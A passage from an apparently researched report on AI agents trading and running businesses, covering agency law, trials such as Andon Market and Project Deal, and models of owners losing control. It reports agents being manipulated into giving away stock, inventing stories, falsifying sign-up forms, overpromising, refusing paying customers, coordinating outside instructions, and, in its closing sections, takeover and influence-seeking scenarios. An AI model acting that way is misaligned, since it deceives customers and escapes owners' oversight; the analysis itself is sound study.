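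Apparent authority does not fit software well. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it rather than as a legal agent. A court could still borrow the reasoning, and the result would depend on what the supplier knew about the workshop. A new supplier that knew nothing could probably rely on the order, but one that had delivered one tonne a month for five years should perhaps have phoned the owner first.

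The doctrine of mistake helps the owner less. The agent meant to order ten tonnes and did. It was wrong about future prices, but contract law generally treats a bad forecast as a risk of doing business. Even the regular supplier may hold her to a deal it knows is foolish. She would have a much better case if the agent had meant to order one tonne but written ten, and the supplier had noticed.

Under the Model Law, the order is attributable to the firm, however surprising it was. Article 8 would not help the owner against the new supplier, which had no reason to think the order unexpected. Against the regular supplier, she would still have to show that she could not reasonably have expected it. Five years of small orders support that claim, but her instruction weakens it. Hadfield and Koh compare instructions with incomplete contracts, which suggests that someone who gives an agent a vague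 goal should expect it to fill the gaps in ways she did not intend.

| Rule | New supplier | Regular supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent authority | Firm probably bound | Firm may escape, because the supplier should have checked |
| Mistake | Firm bound | Firm bound |
| Model Law without article 8 | Firm bound, unless other contract law releases it | The same |
| Model Law with article 8 | Firm bound | Firm escapes if it could not reasonably have expected the order |

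The European Law Institute's draft clauses would protect the owner better if she had been specific. If she and the supplier had agreed to cap automated orders at two tonnes, an order for ten would be an unexpected outcome and, in the simplest version of the clauses, would not bind her. If the only objective were "raise profit", she would struggle to show that the agent had departed from it.

In most of these versions the firm bears the loss. If it is a limited company and runs out of money, the supplier and the firm's other creditors bear the rest. Where the firm does not bear the loss, the supplier is left with aluminium worth less than it expected. A human manager who exceeded his authority might owe compensation, but the software has no assets, so the owner would have to seek compensation from the companies behind it.

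### When several companies supply the agent

One company may have trained the language model, and a second may have built the purchasing agent by training the model further and adding instructions that the customer never sees. The owner then added two words of her own. Hadfield and Koh describe how each of these layers affects what a model does. The bet on aluminium could have come from any of them, or from a combination that no company tested.

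UNCITRAL recognises that businesses now rely on systems they neither run nor fully control, but its Model Law covers only the parties to the contract. The owner must pay the aluminium supplier first and then seek compensation from the agent's provider under whatever agreement she has with it. If that agreement caps the provider's liability at one year's fees, say $6,000, she can recover at most that much of her $360,000.

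She has no contract with the company that trained the model, and in many countries negligence law rarely compensates strangers for purely financial losses. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, but only individuals can claim compensation under it, so it would not help a company. She would also need evidence of what went wrong, and the UNCITRAL guide acknowledges that a provider may be entitled to keep its system's design secret.

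Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, expect these difficulties to influence which work firms hand to outsiders. They distinguish where a customer starts a task from where someone checks the result, signs it off and answers for it. Agents make the first easy to move between companies, but not always the second. A workshop can buy in software that reads invoices, because errors are easy to find and the supplier can promise to correct them. An auditor's signature is harder to move, because whoever signs has to answer for the work. This weakens the case for the "headless" firm wherever somebody has to answer for the whole job.

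They also describe a problem they call rule debt. Instructions to agents, such as how to rank suppliers, can pile up outside a company's official systems, with no one in charge of them and no record of changes or tests. The company remains responsible for decisions made under rules it may no longer be able to list.

### Paying and deciding

The law attributes the AI agent's actions to the firm, so the aluminium supplier knows whom to sue. This attribution does not depend on whether the owner chose the contract, understood it or could have stopped it. UNCITRAL's drafters avoided the word "decision" for what automated systems do, so as not to imply that the systems have a will of their own. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the owner keeps formal authority over every order her agent places, whether or not she has any real authority left.

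Liability gives her a reason to supervise the agent, but only while supervision costs less than the mistakes it prevents. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 small contracts a month, a careful check costs $10 each, and the bad ones cost the firm $2,000 in total. Checking them all would cost $10,000, so she does better to pay for the mistakes and let the agent choose, even though this leaves her liable for 1,000 contracts she didn't decide on.

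## How well do AI agents trade and run businesses today?

An owner who lets an AI agent make a thousand small contracts a month loses money on the bad ones, so she needs to know how well the agent trades. By December 2026, AI agents could bargain over second-hand goods, hire shop assistants and run a vending machine at a profit. They had not yet made a profit from a shop, a café or any of fifteen online businesses. People also did more of the work in these companies than the term "AI-run" suggests.

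### Vending machines

In mid-2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs opened a small vending shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and had the language model Claude run it, in a trial called Project Vend. The agent, named Claudius, managed stock, prices and orders for several weeks, and at first it lost money through a discount scheme and other errors, according to the technology company IntuitionLabs. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Andon Labs' own later account, reports that the agent gave goods away, refused good offers and believed it had a body.

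Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that the company's agents used tools well and handled smaller tasks, but that they all planned badly and often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. None had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in.

Newer models did better. Andon Labs dates the first profitable AI-run vending machines to the end of 2025. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted in June 2026 that people could do much better.

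But news came in December 2025 that an AI-run vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom had gone bankrupt. Reporters had talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* mentions a free PlayStation and an order for a live fish. The reporters were trying to break the machine, unlike most office workers buying snacks. But a firm's AI purchasing agent will meet suppliers who have more to gain from tricking it than the reporters did.

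Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation called Vending-Bench, which it began building in late 2024. One early model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, acted as if its bank account had been hacked and tried to contact the FBI. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human score, which IntuitionLabs gives as $844.

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 to run a vending machine business for a simulated year. The model has to find suppliers online, order by email, stock the machine and set prices. It pays $2 a day for the site, and the run ends early if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or promise one product and send another. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

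By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average closing balance of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. The record had been rising by about $822 a month. Andon Labs found that the best models kept working at a steady rate all year and bought cheaply, either by haggling persistently or by finding better suppliers.

These scores measure a model's ability to buy stock and keep a business running more than its ability to find a business opportunity. The simulation supplies a site and customers, whose numbers depend on the weekday, season, weather and price, so the model never has to work out whether anyone wants a vending machine there.

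### Bargaining over second-hand goods

In December 2025 Anthropic ran a market in which AI agents represented both buyers and sellers, and it published the results in *Project Deal* (April 2026). Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each person got a $100 budget and an agent with instructions drawn from the interview. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in the company's Slack channels. Nobody could approve, change or stop a deal while the market was running.

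The agents made 186 deals over more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000. They bargained in ordinary language, with no fixed procedure for making offers. Participants rated the fairness of deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another agent invented a story about moving house while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog.

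Anthropic had secretly run the market four times. In two runs, including the one that led to real exchanges, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Those with Opus completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker model cost a participant 12 or 13 per cent of the price. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another run.

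If the bicycle-parts firm bought $500,000 of materials a year through an agent that overpaid by 12 per cent, it would lose $60,000. The real loss would probably be smaller because screws and aluminium, unlike an old folding bicycle, have market prices.

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Anthropic also asked the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other to rank their results, without telling them which model had produced which. Seventeen preferred their Opus results and eleven preferred their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

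Better instructions did not make up for a weaker model. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on whether their items sold, the selling prices or what the participants paid as buyers. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews.

The participants were volunteers from the company that makes Claude, trading spare belongings with colleagues, and each had $100 from their employer to spend, so they had little reason to cheat. Three of the four markets were hypothetical, and only 52 of the 69 people finished the survey. The trial is good evidence that agents can close simple deals between willing parties and reasonable evidence that a stronger model gets better prices, but it is much weaker evidence about how agents would handle a supplier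 who lies.

### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs gave an agent a much harder job in April 2026. The founders signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave a debit card to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They told it to make a profit. Andon Market opened on 10 April, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026).

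Luna found painters and other contractors, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants. It also designed the brand, chose the stock and set prices and opening hours (Stan, 2026, *The AI store manager fired its first human*). It monitors the shop through security cameras and talks to customers by telephone. Andon Labs obtained the permits and formally employs the staff, with guaranteed pay.

The first weeks went badly. Luna made mistakes with the staff rota and kept ordering candles. Early losses came to about $13,000, according to Accounting Today. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Luna's own account after 13 days, *On Running a Real Business*, is more positive, and lists a book club and deals to sell local artists' work on commission.

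In August Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to the conversation logs, Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It gave the employee warnings and extra training but took no further action until Andon Labs asked it to look up its rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

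By September, the shop had about $62,000 of its $100,000 left. It had sold 800 products for about $25,000 and spent about $26,000 on Anthropic's models, according to Spiegel figures in Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. An SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot put the remaining balance at $60,000 and found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon.

Even these figures seem to understate the losses. If all the revenue went into the account, the shop had spent about $63,000 from it. The AI bill and four months' rent would account for $56,000 of that, leaving $7,000. That could hardly have paid for the stock, the decorating and several months' wages for two full-time employees, so Andon Labs was probably paying some costs separately.

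The staff also corrected Luna's decisions. Luna had planned a shop without price tags, where customers would phone it to ask what things cost. The staff labelled the goods anyway, although Luna still set the prices. One book with a printed price of $25 was labelled $48. Felix Carson, a clerk, told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the shop and the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignores instructions to check something in the back because doing so would leave the sales floor unattended. Even so, he called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

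At about the same time, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that in its first week Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for the sandwiches, because fresh ones kept spoiling. The café did pass a Swedish labour inspection.

Andon Labs reported in September 2026 that both businesses were still losing money, partly because of high rents and wages. The company thought each new model had noticeably improved the businesses, and expected them to become profitable eventually.

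Andon Labs makes its money by testing AI systems, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees little purpose in the shop except to advertise the company. That is a good reason to doubt Petersson's claim in June that the company's businesses had no human decision-makers, and the August dismissal contradicts that claim. The financial figures are more credible, because the company displays them in the shop and online even though they are embarrassing.

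### Economies made only of agents

Luna had human owners, employees and customers. *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) tested whether agents in simulated worlds without people would start trading if nobody told them to act as buyers and sellers. Half of the 24 worlds used GPT models and half used DeepSeek models. Each world contained six identical agents and lasted up to 25 days. An agent started with 38 credits and paid 3 a day, plus a small charge each time it used its model. It could earn 14, 22 or 34 credits for solving a cybersecurity puzzle, but only three puzzles were available each day. In most of the worlds, an agent that ran out of credits dropped out.

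The researchers first tried a single world with no puzzles to solve. The agents sent 83 messages and chose how to distribute public supplies, but transferred no credits to one another. In the 12 main worlds, which offered paid work, agents made 86 transfers, including loans, though two of the worlds had none. Of these transfers, 34 went to agents that could not afford the next day's charge, and 32 of those gave the recipient enough to pay it and keep going.

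In six of these worlds, the agents elected one agent to assign the puzzles. In the other six they held the same elections, but the winner had only a title and the software assigned puzzles at random. Where winners had real power, they gave themselves more of the work, and inequality in access to work and in credits was 0.085 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. But puzzles went unassigned on fewer days, and the longest any agent went without work was shorter. Agents promised one another access to work or traded votes for it only in the worlds where the winner assigned the puzzles.

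To test whether words such as "election" had simply prompted the models to imitate politics, Zhang and Shang replaced the political terms with neutral symbols in four further worlds. The agents still competed for the right to assign work. In another four worlds, credits no longer affected whether an agent could continue. Transfers fell from 41 to 1, but the agents still held 89 contested elections.

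Each comparison used only three to six worlds of each kind, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the results suggest that someone looking for power among a firm's agents should check which of them can assign work or move money, whatever their job titles. The agents also earned only 944 credits in the 12 main worlds, on top of the 2,736 they received at the start, so on average they lasted 11 of the 25 days.

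### Fifteen online businesses

Andon Labs' most direct test of whether agents can make money, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, began on 30 November 2026. Three of the strongest models each started five real online businesses based on their own ideas. Each business got $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, email and web hosting, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The models had to deliver within 24 hours, and could not send unsolicited sales messages or sell anything that a customer could get by asking a chatbot.

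After 77 hours, all fifteen had lost money:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it did very little. It spent $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it interpreted the delivery rule too strictly. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the test, Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, but it based this more on pessimistic assumptions than on data.

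Fable earned most of its revenue from same-day funeral programmes and energy reports that builders need for permits. The funeral business also made the largest loss of all, $503.

Astra asked for human help 21 times, although people were not supposed to help, and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Neon was the most independent and completed tasks that the other models passed to a person. But it twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do, and promised customers things it did not yet have. An owner might welcome Neon's independence but could be held responsible for the false forms.

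Faisal reports that about 1.7 per cent of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with roughly 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. At 4 per cent, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640. Fable's five businesses spent about $1,710, so they would still have lost a little, even before the cost of running the model, which Andon Labs left out. A loss that small in the first three days would discourage few founders, and a longer test could well end differently.

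### Doing the work and making a profit

Agents have improved much faster at set tasks. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent initially scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2.

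According to Hong's 2026 piece *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and found that none met its standard for an employee.

A freelance project also leaves out much of what a business owner does, because the client has already decided that the work is worth paying for and described what they want. Luna had to guess what people in one neighbourhood would buy, and ordering candles well wouldn't help if they didn't want candles. Axel Backlund, Andon Labs' other founder, said in *When an AI agent opens a new store* that Luna could buy stock, set prices and find staff, but that making a profit might take "something more strategic".

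An owner also has to keep many jobs going at once. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to Vendo, another Andon Labs agent. It resisted their attempts to trick it, including a forged letter from the hotel. But it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference. Petersson said Vendo was very good at a single task but became overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel.

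An agent that does good work can also lose money because of its costs. Andon Market's AI bill was higher than its revenue, so it would have lost money even with free stock, free premises and unpaid staff. A cheaper model would solve only part of the problem.

None of these real businesses was compared with a similar one run by a human, so it is hard to say how much of the loss the agents caused. Rothschild's complaint that researchers should compare agents with the people they would replace applies strongly here. An experienced shopkeeper might also have lost money in her first five months at that rent, especially if her backers wanted an interesting experiment as well as a profit.

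### How much trade do agents conduct?

Consumer agents have far more users than any of these trials. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its agent, Muse, within a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026).

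The number of accounts is a poor measure of how much the agents buy, because one user may let Muse do the weekly shopping while another only asks it for recipes. Even someone counting purchases would need to separate goods the agent chose from goods the user chose and the agent just paid for.

Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, looked for signs that economic activity worldwide was passing to AI agents. They note that globally comparable data on the tasks firms delegate to AI do not yet exist, so they relied on indirect measures, such as investment in AI, the number of firms that use it and electricity consumption by data centres. All of these could rise sharply even if people still made every purchase themselves.

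The best direct count is still that of x402 payments, where genuine trade came to at most $20.3 million over nine months. Project Deal, Andon Market and the fifteen online businesses together sold about $30,000 of goods and services. These figures exclude purchases that consumer agents make with ordinary cards, which could add up to much more.

### How much did people still decide?

On the four degrees of control, most of these agents reached the second, where they make decisions that people can reverse:

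| Case | What agents decided | What people decided or did | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects | How to do the work | Wrote the brief and judged the result | First |
| Muse's purchases | Which products to suggest | Approved each purchase | First, though Muse narrows the choice |
| Vending machines | Stock, prices and orders | Stepped in regularly, at least in 2025 | Second |
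| Andon Market | Stock, prices, hours and whom to hire | Signed the lease, got permits, employed the staff and confirmed the dismissal | Second |
| Fifteen online businesses | What to sell and how to advertise it | Set the rules, supplied the money and helped with some tasks | Second |
| Project Deal | What to trade, with whom and at what price | Set budgets and gave instructions beforehand | Third, for the length of the trial |

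Project Deal reached the third degree only because Anthropic's rules kept people out. The average participant had five or six deals and could easily have checked them all. Anthropic said it did not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

Dots are harder to place because their placement depends on the user. A user who reads every receipt and returns what she doesn't want keeps the agent at the second degree. If she connects her bank card and stops reading the receipts, she still has the right to cancel a purchase but will rarely know when to use it.

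No agent in the real trials reached the fourth degree. Andon Labs signed the lease for Luna's shop, funded Luna's account and employs the staff, so it could close the shop at any time. The staff could also keep up with what Luna was doing, because Andon Market sold only about 800 products in four months, or fewer than seven a day. They had time to notice problems such as the missing price tags on the shelves.

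## Could people lose control of firms they still own?

An owner could lose control of her firm without selling any shares if she let AI agents take over its decisions one at a time until she could no longer check or reverse them. The real businesses that agents had run by December 2026, such as Andon Market, were nowhere near this point. Writers on the subject disagree about whether competition would push owners that far, and about how much their shares would be worth to them if it did.

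### How delegation could become hard to reverse

Firms start delegating to AI agents because the agents are cheaper and faster than staff. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a firm can copy an agent for the price of the computing power, run it day and night and retrain it quickly, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also follow minimum-wage and safety laws and pay social security contributions for their staff, and few of these requirements apply to software. When the bicycle-parts firm gets busy, its owner therefore adds a second purchasing agent instead of a second clerk.

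Her rivals delegate too. Suppose a bicycle maker asks three firms to quote for 4,000 hubs. Agents at two of them reply within minutes. The owner reads every quotation before it goes out, so hers arrives the next morning, after the bicycle maker has ordered from a rival. After losing a few orders like this, she lets her agent send quotations below $10,000 on its own, and later raises the limit to $50,000. Each change makes sense given what her rivals are doing, even if all three owners would prefer to quote more slowly and carefully. Critch describes this competitive pressure as a control loop, because faster firms keep growing at the expense of slower ones.

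Review then becomes the bottleneck. If the owner needs five minutes to check an order, 30 orders a day take her two and a half hours, and 3,000 would take 250 hours. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that more computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. They think this explains why the first popular AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds. The owner, however, may need a year to find out whether her agent chose a good supplier. She could have a second agent check the first, but Catalini and colleagues warn that both may miss the same errors and give her false confidence.

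Meanwhile, skills and records move from people to the AI system. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, even before it does. Catalini and colleagues add that firms that automate junior work also stop developing senior staff. The workshop's purchasing manager learned to judge suppliers through years of handling routine orders. Agents now place those orders, so nobody is learning to succeed him. He also spends his last years at the firm writing down how he judges a foundry, which improves the agents and makes him easier to replace. These predictions are theoretical. Firms could deliberately train people, and Catalini and colleagues expect AI simulations to help people master skills faster.

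Finally, reversing a decision becomes too expensive. In what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, a subordinate can start a project without approval, and the superior can stop it later at a cost. The superior will stop it only if continuing would cost more than stopping. Suppose the agent picks a foundry that will cost the workshop $20,000 more than a better one. If switching costs $5,000, the owner switches. But once the production schedule and a dozen other contracts depend on that foundry, switching might cost $50,000, so she keeps it even though she knows a better one exists.

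The researcher Paul Christiano made a similar argument about the whole economy on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021). He said that once people had delegated the world's work to 100 billion AI "employees", they would have no other way of getting it done, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop them from changing back.

### What the owner loses when she stops checking

Aghion and Tirole's model makes it possible to put numbers on this loss of control. An owner and her subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. The owner learns what every project would bring her with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns the same with probability *e*. If the owner is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because choosing blindly would be worse. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The subordinate's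 proposal therefore decides the matter in this share of cases:

(1 − *E*) × *e*

Suppose the purchasing agent is informed 95 per cent of the time. While the owner still studies most decisions and is informed 60 per cent of the time, the agent's proposal determines the outcome in 38 per cent of cases. If the number of decisions grows until she is informed about only 5 per cent of them, the agent's proposal determines the outcome in about 90 per cent of cases, even though she owns as much of the firm as before.

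Whether she should mind depends on how well the agent's aims match hers. Let *B* be the profit from her favourite project, and let *α* be the fraction of that profit she can expect from the agent's favourite. If the two always agree, *α* is 1. Before subtracting the cost of her own time, her expected profit is:

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*

With *B* at $100,000 and *e* at 0.95, this gives:

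| Match between aims (*α*) | Profit if *E* = 0.60 | Profit if *E* = 0.05 | Loss from checking less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $98,000 | $95,250 | $2,750 |
| 0.9 | $94,200 | $86,225 | $7,975 |
| 0.5 | $79,000 | $50,125 | $28,875 |
| 0.1 | $63,800 | $14,025 | $49,775 |

If checking less saves her $10,000 worth of time, she comes out ahead when *α* is 0.9 or more and well behind when it is 0.5 or less. Giving real authority to an agent whose goals nearly match the owner's is therefore good management. The danger is misjudging *α*. In the model she knows it, but a real owner has to estimate it from what the agent does, and an owner who understands one decision in twenty has little evidence to use.

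A better-informed agent also gives her less reason to check. Being informed is worth (1 − *αe*) × *B* to her. With *α* at 0.9, that value falls from $55,000 to $14,500 as *e* rises from 0.50 to 0.95. Urgency also reduces her reason to check, because investigating delays the profit. Having many owners usually weakens the incentive too. If 10,000 shareholders owned the firm equally, each would gain only $1.45 from information worth $14,500 to a sole owner, and each would prefer someone else to do the checking.

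In one respect, AI agents should be easier to control than the people in the model. A human subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a superior does best to take on slightly too much work, because this assures her staff that she won't interfere too often. An AI agent needs no such assurance, so its owner can overrule it often without making it less thorough.

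Aghion and Tirole also suggest ways to find out who has real authority. Researchers could count how often superiors overrule their subordinates, although a low count may only mean that subordinates have stopped proposing what their superiors would refuse. They could also look at whom outsiders try to persuade. If spring makers stop phoning the owner and start rewriting their catalogues to suit her agent, the agent probably chooses the springs.

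### Five accounts of how far it could go

Five accounts extend this reasoning from a single firm to the whole economy. They differ mainly on what would push people out.

In *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander described how the pursuit of profit could lead people to lose control of firms. He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders want a comfortable retirement. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots because each replacement is more profitable. Then an automated investment fund takes over the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Such an economy could grow quickly while doing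 almost nothing that anybody wants. Alexander called this speculation, and thought that superintelligent AI would probably arrive too suddenly for such an economy to develop.

Competition also drives Critch's production web, in which automated companies trade mainly with one another, but Critch explains more fully why nobody stops it. The companies supply people with plenty of cheap goods, so competition authorities that judge companies by their effect on consumers have no grounds to act against them. In one version, governments demand detailed reports on the companies' activities. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries either do the same or fall behind.

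It is less clear why the companies would keep producing things their shareholders don't want. A software chief executive that served its shareholders well would presumably warn the board. But a board under pressure from faster rivals might agree with the warning and still tell the software to consult it less often.

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a future in which AI makes it much easier to achieve goals that people can measure quickly, such as increasing an investor's wealth on paper. AI helps less with goals that are hard to measure, such as increasing her effective control over resources. Companies therefore become very good at raising profits, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Their investors grow richer and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded.

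Catalini and colleagues describe a similar outcome, which they call a "hollow economy", in which agents produce more and more output that meets the official targets but misses what people wanted. Christiano expects human reasoning to become too weak to compete with AI systems that improve by trial and error, whereas Catalini and colleagues think the immediate problem is that checking agents' work costs too much. That leaves more room for people to fix the problem by paying for more checks or making them cheaper.

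In the second half of his post, Christiano considers AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Training favours whatever performs well, and a system that sought influence would perform well to get it. Such systems would make themselves useful and look harmless until people could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. Military leaders might then issue orders that had no effect. Christiano thought it very plausible that training would produce such systems by default, but he did not know how often.

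Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if no AI system tried to take it from them, because the economy would no longer depend on their work and spending. Strikes would not halt production, and a boycott by people without wages would cost a company little. In the milder version, which they call relative disempowerment, people live well on dividends or state payments while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even as the economy grows.

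| Account | What pushes people out | What owners keep | Who ends up in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ascended Economy?* | Each step in automating the company raises profit | Shares, at the end of a long chain | Nobody, at least at first |
| Critch's production web | Faster companies outgrow slower ones | Seats on boards that no longer understand the business | Nobody |
| *What failure looks like*, first half | AI pursues targets that people can measure | Growing wealth on paper | Nobody |
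| *What failure looks like*, second half | AI systems seek influence | Nominal authority | AI systems |
| Kulveit and colleagues | The economy no longer needs people's work | Possibly an income | Nobody, or AI systems |
| Catalini and colleagues | Checking costs more than producing | Profits from unchecked output | Nobody |

### Does agency theory predict a disaster?

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. Economists have long studied what happens when people hire agents who know more than they do. Such agents can earn extra pay, called agency rents, and the people who hire them get less than they hoped for. The standard models already assume that agents are perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely clever, yet these models typically predict modest rents and losses.

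Hanson expects gains and losses to grow together. If a firm makes $100,000 and loses $10,000 of it to agency problems, the same firm with agents twice as productive might make $200,000 and lose $20,000, leaving the owner with twice as much. He also imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubts that the child would be worse off with cleverer ones.

Aghion and Tirole's model partly supports him. Even if *α* is 0.5 and the owner is informed 5 per cent of the time, raising *e* from 0.50 to 0.95 increases her expected profit from $28,750 to $50,125. But the model assumes that the agent's favourite project is better for her than doing nothing, and that she keeps the power to refuse it. Neither assumption holds in Christiano's worst cases. A capable agent may run the firm well for years and then seize control of it, and a contract won't prevent this if the agent controls the force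 needed to enforce it.

Hanson's list of what makes agents hard to manage is also less reassuring than his conclusion. Agents cause more trouble when they can hide what they know and do, when results don't reliably show how much effort they made, when no other agent is quite like them, and when they can easily coordinate with one another. An owner with 3,000 orders a day can't see most of what her agents do, and a purchasing agent with two years of supplier records is hard to replace. The evaluation group METR found in August 2026 that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had acted together outside their instructions. Agency theory therefore gives reasons to worry about particular arrangements, though it doesn't suggest that cleverness alone is dangerous.

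Researchers have since begun to use the theory in this way. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) combines it with the law of agency to analyse the problems that AI agents cause. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies it to scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues a goal of its own. Such an agent has private information and aims that differ from its principal's, a combination economists have studied for decades. Hanson's expectation of modest losses rests on models mostly developed without AI in mind, but even if that expectation is wrong, the theory can still describe the problem well.

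### Would owners stop checking?

Owners lose money when their agents make mistakes, so they have a reason to pay for checks. But they may not bear the whole loss. Suppose checks cost the workshop $2,000 a month and remove a 1 per cent monthly risk of a $300,000 mistake. The expected loss without them is $3,000 a month, so the checks are worth their cost. But if the workshop is a limited company with assets of only $120,000, its owner can lose no more than that, and her expected loss is $1,200 a month. Suppliers and lenders bear the other $1,800. She therefore saves $800 a month, on average, by not checking.

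Competition makes this worse. A rival that skips the checks saves $24,000 a year and has an 89 per cent chance of going a year without an accident. Until one happens, the rival will look better managed. Catalini and colleagues call such hidden risks a "Trojan Horse" externality, and expect it to make unchecked agents the profitable choice for individual firms even when everyone would be better off with checks.

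Competition could also work the other way. When almost anyone can produce cheaply, customers may pay more for output they can trust. A bicycle maker might prefer hubs that come with a guarantee, and a bank might charge less interest to a firm that understands its own orders. In the example, the checks would pay for themselves if they brought in a little over $800 a month through higher prices or cheaper credit. This should work best where customers and lenders can see the difference, as they can with a late delivery. It will work less well where mistakes take years to show up or mostly harm outsiders.

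In the comments on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, argued that partial human control would not last long. If AI systems were still fairly well behaved, people would immediately use them to build better ones and to undo earlier damage, such as the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks on Facebook. If people had already lost the power to do this, they would go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano's post describes what failure might look like, but he said in the same discussion that he thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

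Shulman's argument depends on people with well-behaved agents noticing the damage and agreeing to repair it. That is harder for thousands of competing firms than for a single one. The workshop's owner could ask a good agent to design a slower, safer way of quoting for orders, but she would lose customers to rivals who did not use it.

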